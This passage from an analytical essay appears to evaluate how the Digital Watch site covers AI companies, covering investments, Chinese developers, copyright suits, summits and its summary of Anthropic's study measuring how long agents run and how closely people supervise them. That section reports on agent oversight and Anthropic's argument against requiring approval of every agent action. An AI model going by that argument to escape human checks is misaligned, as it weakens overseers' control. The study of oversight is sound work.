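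Digital Watch has also left it to longer pieces to connect investors with products. In October 2025, it reported that ChatGPT Go, a subscription costing less than $5 a month, had reached 16 more Asian countries, and treated this as competition with Google for users. According to its summary, a later analysis linked the same subscription to investors' expectations and the pressure to make money from AI.

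Two updates about Google's data centres show how uneven Digital Watch's selection of details can be. In late August 2025 it reported a $9 billion investment in Virginia, named the electricity supplier, warned that one site might take up to seven years to become fully operational, and mentioned growing concern about energy demand. In February 2026 it reported Google's $15 billion investment in India, including an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. The facility would have gigawatt-scale computing capacity and a gateway for a subsea cable, on more than 600 acres of land from the state authorities. The update omits the source of the power, the amount of water the site would need, the number of jobs it would create and the period over which Google would spend the money. It cites only Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a state minister who welcomed the deal. Half of its eight sentences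 mention New Delhi, which suggests that nobody edited it closely.

This is a pity, because governments in developing countries are the readers most likely to face such an offer. They would also benefit from a sense of scale. Digital Watch correctly wrote in the Virginia update that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on AI projects. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026 their plans for the year added up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Up to $205 billion of that was from Alphabet, Google's parent, so the whole Indian investment equals about 7% of what Alphabet might spend in one year. A state government that knew this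 might bargain harder over land and power.

### Chinese developers

In October 2025 Digital Watch reported that Alibaba had set up a robotics team within its Qwen laboratory. The update's second sentence connects the team to "China's broader push to lead in robotics", and its last says that Alibaba's investments fit national industrial strategies. In updates from the same months, Digital Watch covered OpenAI's share sale in terms of investors and staff, and Google's Virginia project in terms of its benefits to Virginia. It didn't present either as an instrument of American policy, although Washington had its own ambitions in AI.

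The Chinese framing isn't hostile, and the Alibaba update is if anything too generous. It repeats the argument of Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that cheap open-source models will spread faster than expensive American ones, and offers no opposing view. It reports that seven Qwen models were in the top ten on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without explaining what the ranking measures. It also says Alibaba planned to raise its spending on AI infrastructure to 380 billion yuan over three years, without giving the earlier figure. Converting the new figure to dollars would have shown the scale of the "push to lead", since it comes to roughly $53 billion, or about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of the upper figure for Alphabet's spending in 2026.

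Digital Watch was more neutral in April 2026, when it reported that China's internet regulator had warned several services owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. It treated the warning as routine enforcement, much as it might have treated one from a European regulator. Two items are too few to establish a pattern, and the contrast with its coverage of American companies had weakened by June, when issue 267 described frontier models as strategic infrastructure that Washington could switch off.

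That issue lists options for countries that depend on American AI, among them managed dependence, trusted access and regional capacity, but never mentions the Chinese models that anyone can download and run. This is a gap because these models were the most obvious alternative for a small state that had just lost access to Fable 5, though they carry their own risks and some governments would refuse them. Digital Watch had reported Tsai's case for them eight months earlier.

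### Copyright

Copyright suits are hard to summarise briefly, as the case three authors brought against Anthropic in 2024 shows. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using copyrighted books to create an AI model was fair use, which needs no licence, Fortune (2025) reported. He treated Anthropic's downloading of pirated books as a separate matter and let it go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) says the trial was due in December 2025, but Anthropic settled first. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the company would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book in the class that it had taken from two pirate libraries.

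A headline would therefore be wrong if it said that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion for training on books, or that the courts had settled whether such training is fair use. Anthropic's deputy general counsel came close to the second mistake in July 2026, when she called Alsup's decision a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use", according to Fortune (2026). Alsup is one trial judge, and his ruling doesn't bind the judges in the dozens of similar suits still under way. A second judge gave the settlement final approval that month, by which time authors and publishers had claimed payment for more than 91% of the works. Several appeals followed, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records.

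A single search of dig.watch found no update on this case, which isn't enough to show that Digital Watch missed it. Its handling of other disputes over content is mixed. In August 2025 it reported that Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, had accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to copy pages whose owners had asked bots to stay away. The update carefully marks the claims as allegations and includes Perplexity's denial, which dismissed Cloudflare's report as a "sales pitch". It also notes that Cloudflare had just opened a marketplace where publishers can charge AI companies for access, so readers can see that Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute. Its only omission is whether ignoring such a request breaks any law.

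Later that month Digital Watch reported that Perplexity would pay publishers from a reported $42.5 million pool through a new service, Comet Plus. It mentioned that publishers had long accused AI services of exploiting their work, but not that Cloudflare had accused Perplexity itself only weeks before. Without that background, the plan looks more like generosity than it should.

Digital Watch is more precise about legislation. Issue 267 reported that the Swiss House of Representatives had voted by 157 to 29, with two abstentions, to have the government examine whether a media copyright bill should cover AI applications, and that the Senate had agreed unanimously. It also explained well why this matters: chatbots now give people the news extracts that publishers once wanted search engines to pay for. The April monthly reported a unanimous US Supreme Court ruling that an internet provider is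 liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it designed its service for unlawful activity or actively induced the infringement. Digital Watch named the justice who wrote the opinion but not the case, and didn't discuss whether AI companies could use the same defence when their users generate infringing material.

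## How does it link company news to governance, and how accurate are its summaries?

Digital Watch links company news, such as product launches and share sales, to governance in three main ways. It files the news under a policy issue, adds a short note on why it matters, or reports on companies alongside governments in its summit coverage.

### Labels, notes and summits

The way of linking company news to governance that takes the least effort is to file each update under policy issues, which are grouped into the seven baskets. Updates appear on each issue's listing page, so someone who follows cybersecurity will come across news about Anthropic without looking for it. But the labels come without explanation, and some are hard to explain. Digital Watch's *Free plan users can now transfer data to Claude* describes a tool for moving a user's history from a rival chatbot to Claude. It appears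 under content policy and cybersecurity, on the same page as *Deepfake scams target Indian global executives*. The obvious policy question is data portability, meaning people's ability to take their data from one service to another, and neither label mentions it.

Similarly, Digital Watch's *Microsoft and NVIDIA expand partnership with Anthropic* appears under digital standards, although its main news is that the two companies committed a combined $15 billion to a developer they also do business with, which is a matter for competition authorities. A competition official may, however, have found the update under another label.

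The notes in DW Weekly, which in 2023 had the heading "Why is it relevant?", do explain why a story matters, but their quality varies. The note on the OpenAI board crisis in DW Weekly #138 used a rumour about Q* to make a point about transparency. In the same issue, Digital Watch reported that Britain, the US and 16 partner countries had published guidelines for secure AI development, with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its note cited the number of countries as a sign of growing consensus but didn't mention that the companies had helped write guidance for their own products. Another note, on an Italian investigation into data collection for AI training, praised the regulator's seriousness and then added "no doubt they will be pulling their punches", the opposite of what the writer must have meant.

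By January 2026, the heading for these notes was "Why it matters". Digital Watch's *Weekly #246 WEF 2026 in Davos* (2026) includes one after an item on a draft European Parliament report that would make technology companies pay publishers for journalism they use to train models. The note describes the draft as part of a worldwide trend of licensing deals and compensation rules, but gives no example of either.

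Digital Watch's summit coverage puts companies and governments in the same story. Issue 250 led with the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, which drew more than 100 countries and over 20 heads of state. Digital Watch reported that chief executives from firms including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic took part, which it interpreted as "broad engagement across private and public sectors". It also set out Prime Minister Narendra Modi's five principles for AI, one of which calls for avoiding monopolies, but didn't discuss how the participating companies fitted with that principle. It covers governments better in its note on why the summit mattered, where it argues that rules will be easier to implement if the countries that mainly adopt AI, rather than build it, have helped to make them.

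### A count of six updates

On 5 March 2026, Digital Watch's listing for human rights principles held ten short updates, three of them about Anthropic or Google. On a generous reading, all three link company news to governance by naming a law, a public body or a policy question. The update on Anthropic's offer to cooperate with India mentions AI safety institutes and Indian authorities, and the one on Google's Visakhapatnam hub mentions the state authorities that provided the land. The first update listed, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, names no law or public body and counts only because it raises the question of how to monitor AI agents. None of the three adds Digital Watch's own judgement about governance.

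A second listing page, in a copy from 27 April 2026, has ten older items, apparently from mid-2025, starting with Digital Watch's *AI and farmers go head-to-head in China’s rice fields*. Three are about frontier AI companies, and only one of those connects its news to policy. It reports OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant", which came to light in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and OpenAI's intention to support a rule that would let users make ChatGPT their default assistant. The other two, on Microsoft's video maker in Bing and DeepSeek's R1 model, are product news. Again, none of the three includes a judgement about governance.

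In total, four of the six draw a connection and none makes a judgement. Two pages are not a representative sample of the site. The June 2026 update on Claude Fable 5 ended with a "Why does it matter?" note like those in the newsletter, so practice may also have changed.

### Guterres, Anthropic and India

In the March listing, an update on the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appears directly above the one on Anthropic's offer. Guterres told the summit that a handful of countries could not decide the future of AI, and that nobody should leave it "to the whims of a few billionaires". In Anthropic's update, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that India could help lead the response to AI's security and economic risks. He hoped to work with India on testing models, share more information with its authorities, and bring economists, labour groups and officials into regular discussions.

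Digital Watch didn't connect Amodei's offer to Guterres's concern, so readers have to notice the possible conflict themselves. The offer could be an answer to Guterres, because it would give a country outside the usual handful a part in testing frontier models. It could also be an example of what worried him, because a private company would supply both the models and some of the evidence India would use to regulate them. Which reading is right depends on details missing from the update, such as who would design the tests and whether India could publish a bad result.

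The update also leaves out Anthropic's commercial interest. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported Amodei's remarks alongside the opening of an office in Bengaluru, Anthropic's second in Asia. Digital Watch had this information too, since its event report, *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), includes a transcript in which he announces the office, a partnership with the Indian technology company Infosys, and Anthropic's decision to join the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

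Leaving out the commitments was the worst of these omissions, because they were the easiest promise in the speech to check. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* says companies that joined should publish their usage findings by the next summit and report their progress through existing channels, such as the one the G7's Hiroshima AI Process set up. An official in New Delhi could check whether they do both.

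Deutsche Welle came closer to making the link. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) listed the technology executives among the guests, and its lead caption reports that experts warned against letting big technology companies influence the rules for AI. A sentence like that would have connected Digital Watch's two updates without taking a side. Issue 250 instead quoted a milder remark by Guterres about the need for smart policy and did not mention the billionaires.

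The AI-generated event report also has problems. It is several times longer than the speech, which was 769 words. It lists areas of "agreement" and even an "unexpected consensus", although another part of the report correctly identifies Amodei as the only speaker. The transcript renders "Claude's" as "CLODS". Digital Watch warns in a disclaimer that it presents such material uncorrected, which is hard to reconcile with Diplo's description of people checking the quality. An official who is short of time would be better off reading the transcript, which takes a few minutes, than the analysis.

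### Checking the Claude Code update

An AI agent is a system that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Claude Code, for example, is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long such agents work without a person stepping in and how closely people supervise them. Digital Watch summarised the study within two days. Anthropic published the study's methods and limits in detail, so readers can check the summary closely.

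A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The headline figure is Anthropic's measurement of the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Digital Watch reported a "sharp rise in the longest autonomous sessions", with "top users" letting the agent work for more than forty minutes. The direction and rough size are right, and Anthropic also refers loosely to "sessions" in its summary. But the study's percentile ranks turns, not users. Digital Watch also left out the median, so a reader could easily conclude that forty minutes was normal for an experienced programmer. It said these users let the agent run "instead of cutting tasks short", which the study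 doesn't show, and it omitted that the figure had fallen somewhat since mid-January.

The update does better on supervision. Anthropic found that new users let Claude run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch explained this pattern clearly, though without the numbers. It was less careful in the caption on the update's page, where it wrote that experienced users interrupt more often "during complex tasks". This merges two separate results, that experienced users interrupt more and that people in general interrupt more when a task is complex.

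Digital Watch wrote that only a "tiny fraction" of actions had irreversible consequences. Anthropic's figure is 0.8%, so the phrase is fair, but the number would have been shorter and more useful. That figure comes from a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that used Claude through Anthropic's public API, which lets developers build Claude into their own software, so about 8,000 actions in the sample alone were irreversible. The session lengths come from separate data on Claude Code, which the update doesn't distinguish from the API data.

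Its main weakness is that it omits the study's stated limits. Claude classified the actions, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The study covers one company's models over a few months. Many of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Claude also sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement, so the figures may overstate human supervision.

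Digital Watch repeated Anthropic's comparison with the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautioned that this was "not directly comparable" with its own figures, because METR measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. Digital Watch reported the conclusion that agents have less freedom in practice than they could handle, but left out the caution.

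The update, which Digital Watch filed under human rights principles, has a more important gap for officials. It leaves out the recommendation most relevant to lawmakers, Anthropic's advice against rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic argued that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This may be good advice, and the figures on interruptions give it some support, but Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence comes from its own data and its own model's classifications.

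Digital Watch's version is a decent summary of what Anthropic wanted readers to take away. The Decoder, an AI news site, did better by including the percentile and the decline since mid-January. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* did worse. It credited parts of the study to OpenAI and reported the rise to 45 minutes without explaining that it applied only to the longest turns.

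### Brief and neutral?

The main objection to such updates is that they repeat a company's claims without independent comment. For example, in the March listing's three updates on Anthropic and Google, the only person outside the companies whose view Digital Watch reports is the state minister who welcomed Google's investment.

Digital Watch can reasonably defend reporting company news without commentary. It calls itself a "neutral one-stop shop" on its About page, and busy officials may well want to know what happened without reading a debate about it. A writer with 250 words can't properly assess a company's research, and an editor's opinion on every item would make the site less useful to governments that disagree with one another.

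This is a good argument against commentary but a weak one against context, which can be as short as the six words "in the longest 0.1% of turns". Two other updates in the March listing, on a British law firm's interview chatbot and Alberta's AI legal service, had room to mention possible errors or bias, though they attribute the concern only to "observers" and "critics". A short item in Issue 250 reports that the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of technology companies that had agreed on five principles, lacked strong enforcement or independent verification.

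The update on Emmanuel Macron also weakens the claim to neutrality. The French president told the New Delhi summit that European oversight would not stifle innovation, and Digital Watch remarked that there was "not much evidence to back it up". The remark is fair, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply and there could hardly be much evidence either way. Readers would have learned more from that explanation. Still, the remark shows that Digital Watch can question a president's claim about regulation in a few words, and it could do the same for a company's claim about its product.

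When Digital Watch's updates about companies include an opinion, it tends to be favourable. *Anthropic strengthens European growth through Paris and Munich offices* ends by saying that Anthropic's partnerships "reinforce" its "long-term commitment to responsible AI growth". An update on OpenAI's defences against hidden instructions, on the same page as Digital Watch's *Researchers urge governance after LLMs display source-driven bias*, states that the company's measures "ensure" users know what agents are doing on their behalf. Neither sentence attributes the claim to the company, as a neutral digest would.

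Digital Watch is far more willing to judge companies in its longer pieces than in its short updates. On its home page in April 2026, it labelled articles on Claude Mythos and on OpenAI's industrial policy proposals "Analysis" and placed them apart from the updates. The division is sensible, but readers who arrive from a search engine may see only the update.

In that month's newsletter, Digital Watch discussed the same OpenAI proposals, which include a public wealth fund and audits of frontier models, and compared them with a manifesto by two executives of the software company Palantir. It used the loaded term "tech oligarchs" for such leaders and argued that they now saw themselves as designers of institutions. It recommended that a company with major public contracts not be the source of the policies that regulate it. As worded, this recommendation might not apply to Anthropic in India,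 but it raises the same concern about private influence as Guterres's warning. A sentence on it in the February update would have given Indian officials a question to put to Amodei.
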